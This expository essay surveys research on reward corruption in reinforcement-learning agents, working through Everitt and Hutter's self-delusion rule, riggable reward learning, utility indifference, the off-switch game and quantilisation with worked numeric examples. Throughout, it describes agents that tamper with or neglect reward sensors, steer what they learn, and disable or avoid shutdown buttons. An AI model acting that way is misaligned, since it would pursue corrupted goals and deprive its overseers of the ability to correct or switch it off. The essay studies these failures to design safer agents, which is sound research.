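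Everitt and Hutter state their claim more strongly in some places than in others. In a footnote to the long version of their paper, they concede that the agent could technically delude itself by a consistency-preserving action. For example, suppose the chess agent assigned equal probability to the judge counting a loss as −1 and as 1. Flipping the sign of every reward its sensor reports would leave both probabilities at one half, so the action would be allowed, and the agent would then learn the opposite of what the judge meant. They dismiss such cases by citing Assumption 15, under which the agent deludes itself only if it has an incentive to. In the conference version, they do not cite the assumption at this point and instead call inadvertent self-delusion "typically implausible".

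In the long version, the assumption allows no exceptions, and the derivation requires this. The footnote in the conference version is a judgement about what usually happens, like the remark in the discussion that accidents are unlikely in most realistic scenarios. If only this weaker claim is true, the agent will usually learn from the judge's own rewards, but that is not enough if one bad reward can mislead it permanently.

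### An experiment without accidents

Everitt and Hutter also tested their value learner in their toy model of 20 states, where the reward-maximiser always chose a sensor stuck at 3. The model has seven possible rewards, and the value learner has ten candidate utility functions. Some rise or fall steadily from state to state, and others go up and down in waves. The agent begins with a bias towards the simpler ones.

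The value learner had to work out C from its predictions before it could apply the rule. Everitt and Hutter gave it two states that they knew to be free of delusion. In such a state, the predicted probability of each reward must equal the total probability of the candidates that would produce it. Each state gives at most seven equations for ten unknown probabilities, so one state is too few, but they found that two well-chosen states were enough. The value learner recovered C with high precision and then chose among the actions that the rule allowed. Under most settings, those actions led only to states without delusion. The rule usually excluded even the function that flips the sign of every reward, because the agent's initial beliefs were lopsided.

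The experiment shows that the rule can pick out the accurate sensor when an agent knows the result of each action. It can't test Assumption 15, because the programmers built that assumption into the setup. The agent chooses the state it wants, including the delusion function, and gets it. No sensor breaks, no action has a side effect, and nobody else interferes.

The method for finding C also assumes that no accidents occur. Everitt and Hutter suggest that designers could run or simulate an agent in situations where they are sure it is not deluding itself. Outside a simulation, they would also have to be sure nothing else is corrupting the signal. If a sensor were stuck at 3 during one of these trial runs and nobody noticed, the agent would come to predict a 3 in that state. The designers would then take this prediction as a fact about the judge, and the rule would afterwards accept the fault.

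### Learning over many steps

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward. The agent learns only after it has acted, so it cannot use what it learns. With many steps, the agent could use its new beliefs to choose later actions, which would give it further reasons to care what those beliefs will be.

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, extend the rule to this case with what they call a corruption test. The agent predicts what its reward-learning component will believe if the agent follows a given plan. It may follow the plan only if, for every possible reward function, the component's expected future belief equals its present one. They worry that sometimes no plan will pass. For example, the agent may already know what the judge will say while the learning component is still unsure. Hearing the judge would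 then shift the component's belief in a direction the agent can foresee, so listening would fail the test.

They also distinguish two kinds of incentive. An agent has a direct incentive to corrupt its data if it prefers a plan because the corrupted data will mislead the learning component. It has an indirect incentive if it prefers a data-corrupting plan for any other reason, as the robot does when it goes into the shower to clean. The corruption test removes only the direct incentive. They say their 2016 paper deals with deliberate incentives, which resemble direct ones.

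Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, ask more generally when an agent can manipulate what it learns. Their example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent. Being a banker pays 10 and being a doctor pays 1. How far the child can manipulate the answer depends on what it knows about its parents:

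- If the parents are sure to agree, but the child doesn't know on what, it makes no difference whom it asks. The child only finds out a fact about its parents. Armstrong and colleagues call such a process uninfluenceable, because the right reward function depends on the world and not on anything the learner does.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the child has an even chance of hearing "banker" whichever parent it asks. It can't push the expected result either way, so the process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because when the parents disagree, the child's choice of parent decides its career.
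- If the mother is sure to say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable. The child chooses its career by choosing whom to ask.

An agent with a riggable process may even give up reward to steer it. If asking the mother reduces the child's reward by 1, the child will still ask her, because it expects 10 − 1 = 9 as a banker and only 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would have been better by 1 whichever career was the right one. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a best plan never accepts such a loss if the process is unriggable.

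The 2016 rule and the corruption test both resemble unriggability, since they keep the expected belief unchanged. Armstrong and colleagues use another chess example to show that this does not remove every motive for corruption. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. Either way, the probability of ending up with a reward for a white victory is one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will still reverse the reward, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. It does so deliberately, and the corruption test would not stop it, since the expected belief stays at one half.

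"Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online" proves that, given a large enough set of possible worlds, every unriggable learning process leads to the same best behaviour as some uninfluenceable one. But the matching process may contain reward functions that nobody intended. In the example of the child with independent parents, if both parents say "banker" in a given world, the matching process assigns that world a reward function equal to one and a half times the banker's reward minus half the doctor's. The match therefore doesn't show that the child learns what its parents meant.

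One proposal for making a learning process uninfluenceable is to have the agent learn from what would have happened under a fixed default plan. This is like telling a new agent to maximise the reward that someone would have written in an envelope if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could put its own message in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from doing so about what would otherwise have been there.

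They tried this on a small grid with money to the north of the agent, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step costs 0.1. The default plan is to go to the mother, so they treat her answer as correct. They compared an ordinary learner with a counterfactual one, which uses the answer the mother would have given. The table shows what each earns by the mother's standard:

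| What the parents will say | What the ordinary learner does | Ordinary learner | Counterfactual learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", for certain | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", for certain | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
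| Both the same, with either answer equally likely | Asks the father and follows his answer | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents are sure to say "doctor", the ordinary learner avoids asking because it would then get only the doctor's reward. As long as it doesn't ask, it counts each career as half right and values the money at half of 10. The agent deliberately chooses not to ask because of how that affects what it learns.

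The case with four equally likely combinations is more relevant to accidents. The learner has no motive to avoid the mother, since it expects the same from either parent, and it asks the father only because he is closer. It thinks this plan is worth 5.2, but by the mother's standard it is worth less than half that, because her answer differs from his half the time. Removing the learner's incentive to steer the evidence did not prevent it from picking up the wrong goal without seeking to.

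The counterfactual learner avoids these mistakes, but Everitt and Hutter point out that it can't ask for the information it needs and gets it only if the default plan would have produced it. Its learning process also has to be settled before it runs. Armstrong and colleagues think that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so a designer who wants to correct the agent later has to accept some risk of manipulation.

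An uninfluenceable process protects against both accidental and deliberate interference by the agent, since nothing the agent does can change which reward function is right. But the process can still be wrong. Suppose the child has to telephone its mother, and a fault on the line turns every "doctor" into "banker". The answer the child hears depends only on the world, so the process is uninfluenceable, but the child will become a banker whichever of the two its mother said.

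## The constant delusion that an agent has no reason to avoid

The theorem shows that the value learner has no incentive to corrupt its reward, but it does not guarantee that the reward stays intact. Everitt and Hutter concede that their agent might still wirehead inadvertently, for example through the constant delusion that always reports 0. The agent gains nothing from a sensor stuck at 0, but if it also loses nothing, a small convenience can determine whether the sensor keeps working.

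They give two reasons to think this will rarely happen. Tampering takes time the agent could use for something else, and no alteration can make a signal more informative. Both reasons depend on what a working sensor is worth to the agent.

### Indifference to a safety device

An agent can have no incentive to break a device and still have no reason to keep it working. A tenant with nothing against his smoke alarm may take its battery when his remote control runs out, but if he wanted the alarm to work, he would buy another battery for the remote.

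Researchers met the same difference when they tried to design an agent that lets people switch it off. Most goals give an agent a reason to prevent this, because it achieves more if it keeps running. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examine a remedy called utility indifference. If the programmers press the shutdown button, a correction to the agent's utility makes its expected utility equal to what it would have been had they not pressed it. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will then not give up any utility to change the probability of a press.

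By the same proof, the agent will not sacrifice any progress towards its ordinary goal to remain able to shut down. Suppose an action gains it a small amount ε towards that goal but does damage δ to its shutdown behaviour. The agent takes the action however small ε is and however large δ is, because the correction makes up for the damage. In their example, the agent writes software for the heavy machines on a building site. It could make the machines halt when somebody presses the button, but it won't if this takes any extra computing time.

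For this reason, Soares and colleagues list a tendency to repair broken safety measures, or at least to report them, as a separate requirement. Arbital's *Utility indifference* likewise lists wanting to preserve the button separately from not trying to prevent or cause a press. Carey and Everitt (2023) also note in *Human Control* that an indifferent agent may have no incentive to preserve equipment that it uses only for shutting down, or to ensure that it receives correct instructions. They describe a later variant, causal indifference, that makes an agent prepare for either instruction but still gives it no reason to inform the person who issues the instructions.

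In a single decision, the value learner is in much the same position. Under the theorem, the value of an allowed action depends only on the resulting state and the agent's present beliefs about the judge. If the sensor's condition doesn't affect utility, two allowed actions that differ only in whether they break the sensor have the same value, and even a slight advantage to either would decide the choice.

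*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) discusses a similar condition proposed by Elliott Thornley, under which an agent does not care whether anyone has manipulated its button and cares only about the prospects that result. Given some further assumptions, such an agent will reliably prevent a press if it prefers what it predicts will happen without one, and will press the button itself if it prefers what it predicts will happen with one. Some replies to Thornley reject the condition, which allows for an agent that objects to manipulation itself. The value learner has no such objection, only the rule on its actions, so it matters a lot which delusions the rule excludes.

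### Which constant delusions the rule allows

The rule requires B and C to agree in every state that the agent thinks might result. Everitt and Hutter illustrate it with the chess agent that gives u<sub>1</sub> probability 2/3 and u<sub>2</sub> probability 1/3. A loss is worth −1 under u<sub>1</sub> and 1 under u<sub>2</sub>, and the neutral state is worth 0 under both.

According to their example, the agent may combine either state with a constant 0, or with a delusion that swaps −1 and 1. They explain that both delusions preserve the relative likelihood of the evidence for the two candidates. Their own definition gives a different answer. The following check is not in their paper, but it needs only the numbers in the example:

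| State | Delusion | Judge's reward: chances of −1, 0 and 1 (C) | Observed reward: chances of −1, 0 and 1 (B) | Does the rule allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Constant 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Neutral | Swap | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | Yes |
| Losing | Constant 0 | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 0, 1, 0 | No |
| Losing | Swap | 2/3, 0, 1/3 | 1/3, 0, 2/3 | No |

The example is therefore right about the neutral state and wrong about the losing state. If the agent lost and observed a 0, Bayes' rule would not give it new beliefs, because neither candidate assigns a loss the value 0 and the calculation would require dividing by zero. With the swap, the agent would have beliefs, but they would be reversed. It would expect a 2/3 chance of becoming certain of u<sub>2</sub>, although it now assigns u<sub>2</sub> a probability of only 1/3.

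The slip also affects the values that they calculate. They put the value of losing at −1/3 under any of these delusions, but they get this figure from the theorem, which covers only allowed actions. Without the theorem, the value of an action is its expected observed reward. For losing with a swapped signal, this is

2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × (−1) = 1/3,

which is better than the 0 of the neutral state. If the rule really did allow the swap in the losing state, the agent would lose on purpose.

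The theorem still holds, because the rule as defined forbids this action. The rule is stricter than the example suggests. Everitt and Hutter's experiment is consistent with this, since the rule usually excluded the delusion that flips the sign of every reward.

Suppose the agent foresees that its sensor will report reward c in state s, whatever the judge awards. Then B(c | s) = 1, and the rule requires that C(c | s) = 1 as well. Every utility function the agent still considers possible must therefore give s the value c, so the delusion passes the check only if the agent was already certain of that reward. If that certainty is justified, a working sensor would also have reported c, and the first false reading is the same as a true one.

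The damage comes later, if the sensor stays broken. Suppose the chess agent is a robot that is short of time and can reach the neutral state by moving one more piece. If it reaches straight across the table, it will pull out the sensor's cable, and the sensor will read 0 from then on. If it reaches round the cable, there is a 5 per cent chance that it will run out of time and lose. Reaching round is worth 0.05 × (−1/3), or about −0.017, while reaching across is worth 0. The rule allows the robot to reach across because it was certain of a 0 anyway, so it pulls out the cable.

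The robot knows what will happen to the sensor, but that is not why it reaches across. It would have made the same movement if the cable had been safely under the table. The delusion is accidental in the sense that it is an unsought side effect, and the rule doesn't prevent it. Everitt and Hutter's assumption excludes this kind of case on the strict reading of "deliberate".

The rule forbids the robot's next move if it might lead to the losing state, because the robot knows that its sensor will read 0 whatever happens. The robot can therefore only go to the neutral state, where it has nothing to learn. In a world where no state is certain to have value 0, the robot would have no allowed action at all, although Everitt and Hutter assume that there is always at least one.

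### Delusions the agent does not foresee

The rule compares two sets of the agent's own beliefs, so it can't exclude a delusion that those beliefs leave out. The agent may give the deluded state zero probability, for instance because it doesn't know that a cable is loose, and the rule doesn't cover states with zero probability. Or the agent may foresee the state but not what the sensor will do there, like the house robot on its first visit to the shower. The agent then predicts the rewards that the judge would give, so the rule allows the action.

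Suppose the chess agent believes its sensor works, but when it loses a game, an unforeseen fault turns the judge's −1 into a 1. The agent becomes certain of u<sub>2</sub>, although u<sub>1</sub> is true. The same would happen if it had tampered with the sensor itself, because the learning rule doesn't depend on where the 1 came from. The agent will then value each further loss at 1, while the judge values it at −1.

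If the sensor stays stuck at 1 and the agent learns to predict this, the rule will reinforce the error. In the losing state, the agent now expects to observe a 1 and is certain that the judge would give a 1, so losing passes the test. The neutral state fails because both candidates give it 0 while the sensor will report 1. The rule was supposed to keep the agent away from stuck sensors, but here it allows only the losing state.

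An unforeseen fault that reports 0 after a loss would be easier to deal with than one that reports 1. The agent had considered a reading of 0 impossible, so its designers could have it treat that reading as a sign that something is broken, but a false 1 looks just like a reward the judge might have given.

Sensors that report nothing when they fail are safer than sensors that report a number. *Beyond Optimism* (2024) studies environments in which a monitor sometimes withholds the reward and sends a special symbol instead, so the agent knows it has not seen the reward and doesn't mistake the gap for a 0. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) tests how much of the signal such a learner can do without. Some rewards were permanently hidden, and others appeared only some of the time, even when the agent accepted a penalty to see them. The learner did better than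 an earlier method and kept seeking the rewards it could see, even when only 5 per cent of its attempts to see them succeeded. Missing readings slowed it down but, unlike the false 1 in the chess example, taught it nothing false.

### What it costs to break a sensor, and to protect one

Everitt and Hutter's argument about the effort of tampering is plausible for a sensor in a sealed case. The agent would have to find tools, open the case and work out which wire to cut. It won't take that time away from chess if it gets nothing in return.

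But this argument assumes that a sensor keeps working if the agent leaves it alone, and many sensors don't. Somebody has to wipe the lens, charge the battery and watch out for the cable. If that is the agent's job, protecting the sensor takes more time than neglecting it, so the same reasoning predicts that an indifferent agent will let the sensor fail. The chess robot, for example, would have to accept a small risk of losing to spare the cable, and in a single decision it has no reason to accept any risk.

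*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a small chance of a programming error can change the outcome. In CIRL, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing exactly what the person values. In Carey's game, there is a 10 per cent chance that programmers have given the machine a faulty reward function. In half of those cases, the machine takes an action that reduces the person's reward by 50, so the fault reduces it by 2.5 on average. The person can never gain more than 2 in a game, so the game is not worth playing. If the machine must obey a shutdown instruction and can't avoid it, the person can achieve an average of 0.9.

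Carey then lets the machine take a route on which nobody can shut it down, and compensates it for shutdown so that it is indifferent to being shut down once the person can reach the button. If the route leaves the machine slightly worse off, the machine avoids it and the button works as intended. If the route brings a slight gain, the machine takes it, and no instructions from the person can give the game a positive average. Carey considers such a gain, perhaps from reusing the button's parts for something else, just as realistic as a loss. Adjusting the compensation until the machine is exactly indifferent between the routes doesn't help either, because its choice is then often undefined.

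Designers can influence how much an agent loses by tampering. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that produces cars and can disable its own stop button. The agent leaves the button alone if disabling it means producing fewer cars, and is indifferent if the number of cars stays the same. The paper recommends building the hardware so that tampering would use up substantial physical resources. It also suggests a safety zone around the agent's computer and the equipment that receives its messages, with a negative reward as soon as any object enters.

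A reward sensor could also have a zone like this, which would make the chess robot reach round the cable. But the zone would also penalise the robot for cleaning the lens. A large penalty for interference protects a sensor that runs by itself, but if the sensor needs maintenance, the designers have to keep the penalty for maintaining it small or give the agent a reason to do it.

### How much information a delusion destroys

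Everitt and Hutter's other argument refers to a theorem of information theory called the data processing inequality. Suppose we want to know X and receive a signal Y about it, and somebody then produces Z from Y without looking at X again. The inequality states that

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I, the mutual information, is the average amount by which a signal reduces our uncertainty, measured in bits. A photocopy of a letter can be as informative about the writer as the letter itself, but never more so. In the value learner's case, X is the judge's utility function, Y is the inner reward and Z is the observed reward. Everitt and Hutter add that they expect their agent to prefer being better informed, which would give it a reason to keep the signal intact.

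The inequality allows the two sides to be equal, so not every delusion destroys information. The amounts for the chess agent again follow from the probabilities in the example. Its uncertainty about the utility function is

−(2/3) log<sub>2</sub>(2/3) − (1/3) log<sub>2</sub>(1/3) ≈ 0.918 bits.

The judge's reward removes all of this uncertainty in the losing state but none in the neutral state. In the losing state, only u<sub>1</sub> gives −1 and only u<sub>2</sub> gives 1, so the reward shows which of the two is correct.

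| Sensor | Information in the losing state | Information in the neutral state |
|---|---|---|
| Working | 0.918 bits | 0 bits |
| Stuck at any constant | 0 bits | 0 bits |
| Swapping −1 and 1, known to do so | 0.918 bits | 0 bits |

A known swap loses no information, because anyone who knows about it can swap the readings back. The value learner does not swap them back, because it treats every observed reward as the judge's own. It would receive all the information and draw the opposite conclusion, so a preference for informative signals would not protect it.

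A preference for information would protect the agent from a constant delusion in the losing state, but the rule already forbids that delusion if the agent foresees it. The rule allows a foreseen constant delusion only where the agent is certain of the reward, and there the agent would learn nothing from a working sensor either. The argument from informativeness therefore adds nothing to the rule as long as we consider only the next reading.

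The agent also probably would not prefer to be better informed, because it acts only once in the 2016 model, and information is valuable to it only if it has further decisions to make.

### What a working sensor is worth

Everitt and Hutter leave sequences of decisions for later work, so the following calculation is not theirs. Suppose the chess agent chooses repeatedly between the neutral state and the losing state, with n decisions after the first. It plans using its current beliefs and knows that it can use what it learns in later decisions.

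Without a working sensor, it can do no better than choose the neutral state every time, for a total of 0. With one, it can lose a game to find out what the judge thinks. This costs it 1/3 on average. With probability 1/3, it learns that the judge likes to see it lose, and it can then collect 1 in every later decision. Otherwise, it learns that the judge dislikes losses and stays in the neutral state for 0. Knowing the utility function is therefore worth 1/3 on average in each later decision, and the working sensor is worth

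n/3 − 1/3 = (n − 1)/3

when n is greater than 1. With only one later decision, the sensor is worth nothing, because the test costs as much as it can bring in. With ten, it is worth 3.

The value learner therefore does have a reason to protect its sensor if it has enough decisions ahead of it. With ten decisions ahead, the robot at the chessboard would reach round the cable, since the expected loss from a 5 per cent risk is far less than 3. The compensated agent in *Corrigibility* has no such reason to protect its shutdown behaviour, because it gets back whatever it loses by damaging that behaviour, whereas the value learner is not compensated for losing its sensor.

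But the protection fails if a shortcut that breaks the sensor brings the agent more than (n − 1)/3. The agent will then take the shortcut, knowing that it will never find out what the judge wanted, because it values the side benefit more than that knowledge. The protection also covers only breakage that the agent foresees. The agent has no reason to avoid a puddle if it doesn't know that the water will reach the sensor.

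The sensor's value also depends on how patient the agent is. If each decision counts for only half as much as the one before, the knowledge is worth 1/3 × (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …), which never exceeds 1/3. That is no more than what the agent gives up by running the test, so the sensor is worth nothing to this agent, however many games it still has to play.

The sensor's value also depends on the agent's confidence in u<sub>2</sub>. If the agent gives u<sub>2</sub> a probability p of less than one half, it loses 1 − 2p by running the test and gains p in each of the n later decisions from what it learns. The sensor is then worth (n + 2)p − 1, or nothing if that figure is negative. If p is 0.01, the agent will make an effort to keep its sensor only if it has more than 98 later decisions to make.

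*The Off-Switch Game* (2016) finds a similar pattern for a robot that can let a person decide whether to switch it off. If the person is rational and the robot thinks its planned action might be good or bad, the robot has a strictly positive incentive to leave the off switch working. This incentive grows with the robot's uncertainty and shrinks as the action's expected utility moves away from zero in either direction.

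An agent that is certain of the utility function learns nothing more about it from its sensor, whether or not its certainty is justified. For example, the chess agent that became certain of u<sub>2</sub> because of a single false 1 would let the sensor break for the smallest convenience, even if the fault had since disappeared and the sensor now reported the judge's rewards correctly.

Outside such small examples, an agent can't usually work out what its sensor is worth. In *Active Reinforcement Learning*, Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2020) study agents that see a reward only if they accept a penalty. The central problem for these agents is computing how much knowing the reward will help them in the long run. This is intractable even for multi-armed bandits, where an agent repeatedly chooses among a few options with unknown payoffs, so Krueger and colleagues rely on rules of thumb. An agent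 whose rule of thumb sets the value too low will give up its sensor too readily, without any wish to be deceived.

Even a correct valuation may not be what the designers want. In one *Beyond Optimism* environment, the agent can press a button to turn the monitoring of its reward on or off, and it is penalized while monitoring is on. It has to turn monitoring on to learn where the best reward is. Once it knows, the best policy is to leave monitoring off and collect a reward that it no longer sees. This works because the reward stays where it was. If the designers later decided to reward something else, an agent that left monitoring off would not find out.

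## Sensor faults, software bugs and interference by other people

A sensor can be faulty long before the agent exploits the fault. For example, the house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower may have left the factory with a sensor that wasn't waterproof. Everitt and colleagues classify this as a sensory error, which they distinguish from an agent hijacking its reward channel. The robot has a constant delusion, but only in the shower, because the sensor still works in the kitchen and the hall.

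In 2016, Everitt and Hutter assumed that rewards arrive unaltered unless the agent deliberately deludes itself. In 2017, they and three co-authors wrote that designers often cannot assume that rewards are free of corruption. The two papers conflict if we take the 2016 assumption literally, because the robot's first shower is a counterexample to it. They agree about hijacking, which, according to the later paper, "may require very deliberate sequences of actions". But the 2016 argument also requires that no other kind of corruption occurs, and the 2017 paper treats sensor errors and software bugs as a normal part of the problem. It doesn't measure how often such faults occur.

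### A model of corrupt rewards

To study these faults, Everitt and colleagues extended the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state, here between 0 and 1. In the extended version, a corrupt reward Markov decision process, every state has two rewards. The true reward R(s) measures how good state s is by the designers' intentions. The corruption function C<sub>s</sub> turns it into the observed reward,

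R̂(s) = C<sub>s</sub>(R(s)),

and the agent sees only R̂(s). The corruption function resembles the delusion function, but it starts from what the designers want and not from what the evaluator sends. The difference matters when the evaluator is wrong. In the boat race, the inner and observed rewards agree, but the true reward for circling the lagoon is 0.

The model fixes the corruption function in advance, so an agent can enter or avoid a corrupt state but can't change how a given state corrupts the reward. Ring and Orseau's delusion box has the opposite restriction, since every delusion comes from a program the agent wrote. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens when an agent can influence the corruption function itself.

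They measure performance by regret, the amount of true reward an agent misses compared with the best policy for the world it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent has seen so far. If the robot could earn a true reward of 1 an hour by baking cakes, but spends ten hours in the shower for a true reward of 0, its regret is 10, or 1 per hour. The agent doesn't know which world it is in, so they look at its worst-case regret, the highest regret it could have in any world it considers possible.

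If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no agent does well. Everitt and colleagues prove, in what they call a no-free-lunch theorem, that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy.

The proof pairs each world with a mirror image. In the mirror world, a state with true reward R(s) has true reward 1 − R(s) instead, and the corruption function makes up for the difference, so that the agent observes the same rewards in both worlds. It therefore behaves in the same way in both. Suppose the robot's sensor reads 1 in the shower and 0 in the kitchen, and the robot has ten hours to spend:

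| How the robot spends its time | Regret if the readings are right | Regret if they are the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| Ten hours in the shower | 0 | 10 |
| Ten hours in the kitchen | 10 | 0 |
| Five hours in each | 5 | 5 |

More generally, let G be the true reward that a policy collects over t steps in one world, and let M and m be the most and the least that any policy could collect there. In the mirror world the same policy collects t − G, and the best policy collects t − m. The policy's regrets in the two worlds are therefore M − G and G − m. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. The worst possible policy in the first world has regret M − m, and the theorem follows when we choose the world in which this regret is largest.

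The theorem holds however rare faults are in practice. An agent that can't exclude any pattern of faults learns nothing about the true reward from its readings, so its designers have to tell it something about the faults it may meet. Everitt and colleagues limit the number of corrupt states. Some states may be safe, such as a laboratory where the designers have made sure that the sensor works, and at most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. They rejected the alternative assumption that the true and observed rewards never differ by more than a small amount, because it fails in all their examples. In the shower, for instance, the observed reward is 1 and the true reward is 0.

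### An agent that wants the true reward

Under these limits, they compared an ordinary agent that maximises its observed reward with one that maximises its expected true reward. The second agent treats observed rewards only as evidence of the true reward and allows for up to q states giving false ones. The 2016 value learner, by contrast, treats every reward as accurate.

They also gave both agents an easy environment. The agent can get from any state to any other and stay wherever it likes, and there are plenty of good states. At least half of the risky states, for example, must have a true reward of at least 1/2. Even so, Everitt and colleagues prove that if q is at least 2, there are sets of possible worlds in which the worst-case regret of both agents approaches

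1 − 1/n

per step, where n is the number of risky states. This is close to the worst possible result.

For example, a house might have ten rooms, all of them risky. The sensor reads 0.1 in the cellar, 1.0 in the shower and 0.2, 0.3 and so on up to 0.9 in the other eight rooms. The robot visits every room and, since it thinks faults are unlikely, settles in the shower. But it would see the same readings in a house where the shower is really worth 0.1 and the cellar 1, and only those two rooms are corrupt. In that house the robot earns 0.1 an hour when it could have earned 1, so its average regret is 0.9, or 1 − 1/10. With a hundred rooms and readings from 0.01 to 1, the average regret would be 0.99.

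For the true-reward agent, the proof requires that the agent's initial beliefs lead it to prefer one state to all others after it has seen every reading in some possible world. Nearly all initial beliefs meet this condition. A bigger limitation is that the result describes the worst case. If faults affected two rooms chosen at random, those rooms would seldom be the best and the worst, and the robot would often do well.

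However, an agent that goes where its reading is highest is more likely than one choosing at random to end up where the reading is too high. Everitt and colleagues point out that in the shower and boat race examples, the corrupt states are exactly the ones the agent prefers, which would be very unlikely if its preferences had nothing to do with the corruption.

The true-reward agent tries to maximise true reward, but it lacks the evidence to do so. It observes the shower's reward only while it stands in the shower, so every reading comes from a wet sensor, and repeat visits give the same reading. Everitt and colleagues call such a state "self-aggrandising" because its observed reward is much higher than its true reward and no observation made elsewhere can contradict the observed reward.

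### Learning about a state from elsewhere

One proposed remedy is decoupled feedback, which lets an agent learn about the reward of one state while it is in another. At each step, the agent observes a reward for a randomly chosen state. The observation is blank if the agent can't learn about that state from its current one.

Suppose the kitchen and the shower are each worth 0 or 1, and the robot knows that its sensor fails in at most one of them. With ordinary feedback, the robot learns about each room only while in it, and it reads 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower. Either reading could be wrong, and the robot can rule out only the case in which both are. With decoupled feedback, it can learn about both rooms from each of them. If it reads in both rooms that the kitchen is worth 0 and the shower 1, these values must be correct, because otherwise the sensor would have to fail in both rooms.

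If the kitchen and the shower gave different values for the shower, the robot would know that one of them was faulty but not which one. A report from a third room would show which. When at most q states are corrupt, an agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states. At most q observations are wrong, so at least q + 1 are right, and the right ones all agree. A single observation from a safe state is also enough. Everitt and colleagues prove that if every state meets one of these two conditions, the agent can learn all the true rewards in a finite time, and the true-reward agent's average regret falls to zero in the long run.

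Reaching this long-run result may take a very long time. The proof uses an agent that explores by walking at random, and its upper limit for a five-by-five grid with five actions is about 8 × 10<sup>16</sup> steps. A practical learner would presumably explore more sensibly. The result also doesn't cover the agent that maximises observed reward. Such a robot could learn in the kitchen that the shower is worthless to its owners and still go there for the high readings.

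Everitt and colleagues apply the conditions to four ways of teaching an agent what people want:

| Source of feedback | What the agent can learn about from a given state | Are the conditions likely to hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | Only that state | No, unless nothing is corrupt |
| Watching a supervisor act, as in CIRL | States it can reach in a few steps | Often not |
| Stories | Any state that a story can describe | Yes |
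| Occasional careful evaluations by a person | Any situation the person evaluates, even from a safe laboratory | Yes |

They recommend combining several sources, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents. A robot with more than one source could ask somebody in the kitchen whether it should be in the shower.

Some safety researchers argued that a CIRL agent has no incentive to corrupt its evidence and is therefore not vulnerable. Everitt and colleagues give a counterexample, which we can picture as a robot and a person who move between two rooms. In the second room, whenever the robot leaves the decision to the person, it sees the person choose to stay, but half the time they end up in the first room. The person may want to stay and often fail, or may be trying to leave while the robot's sensors misread the choice in that room. Both explanations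 fit everything the robot can observe. If it considers sensor faults less likely, it will stay in the second room for good, even if the person wanted to leave. This example is far more contrived than the short-circuit in the shower, so Everitt and colleagues think CIRL agents may be less vulnerable than ordinary ones.

Decoupled feedback works only if corruption depends on where the agent is and not on which state it is learning about. This is plausible for a wet sensor, which garbles all the feedback the robot receives in the shower but none in the kitchen. But a person with mistaken ideas about showers will give the same wrong answer about them in every room, so taking the majority answer won't correct the mistake. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that human errors probably call for different assumptions.

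### Choosing at random among good options

An agent that gets only ordinary rewards can still reduce its risk by quantilisation. In the simple version, it visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward reaches some threshold δ, and stays there. If the shower is the only room with an inflated reading and many other rooms also have high readings, the robot will probably pick one of the others.

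The best threshold balances two risks. A low one admits mediocre states, while a high one leaves so few that the corrupt ones make up a large share of the list. When the environment is easy in the sense described above, at least a fraction 1 − δ of all N states reaches the threshold. The agent therefore picks a sound state with a probability of at least 1 − q/((1 − δ)N), and a sound state on the list is worth at least δ. The product of these two numbers is highest when δ = 1 − √(q/N), which limits the average regret to

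1 − (1 − √(q/N))<sup>2</sup>.

Suppose 2 of 2,000 states are corrupt. The best threshold for the quantilising agent is then about 0.97, and more than 60 states reach it. The agent's chance of picking a corrupt one is about 3 per cent, and its average regret is at most about 0.06. The average regret of either of the other agents could be as high as 0.9995.

Many learning programs act at random some of the time, but this doesn't give the same protection. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent with many actions, of which one leads to a good state and all the others lead to a corrupt state with a slightly higher reading. A random action will nearly always take the agent to the corrupt state. A quantilising agent chooses at random between the two states rather than among the actions, so it has a one-half chance of picking the good one.

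They tested quantilisation on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. The grid also had one, two or four goal tiles with a true reward of 0.9, and the empty tiles gave 0.1. They compared quantilisation with two versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. One version took a random action about one step in ten and otherwise took the action with the highest estimate. The other, called softmax, chose every action at random but favoured those with higher estimates. Each program ran 100 times, for a million steps each time. The table gives the average true reward per step. The last row is not from their paper and shows the average for an agent that picks with equal probability among the tiles with an observed reward of at least 0.9.

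| Agent | One goal tile | Two goal tiles | Four goal tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Softmax Q-learning | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Quantilising, threshold 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
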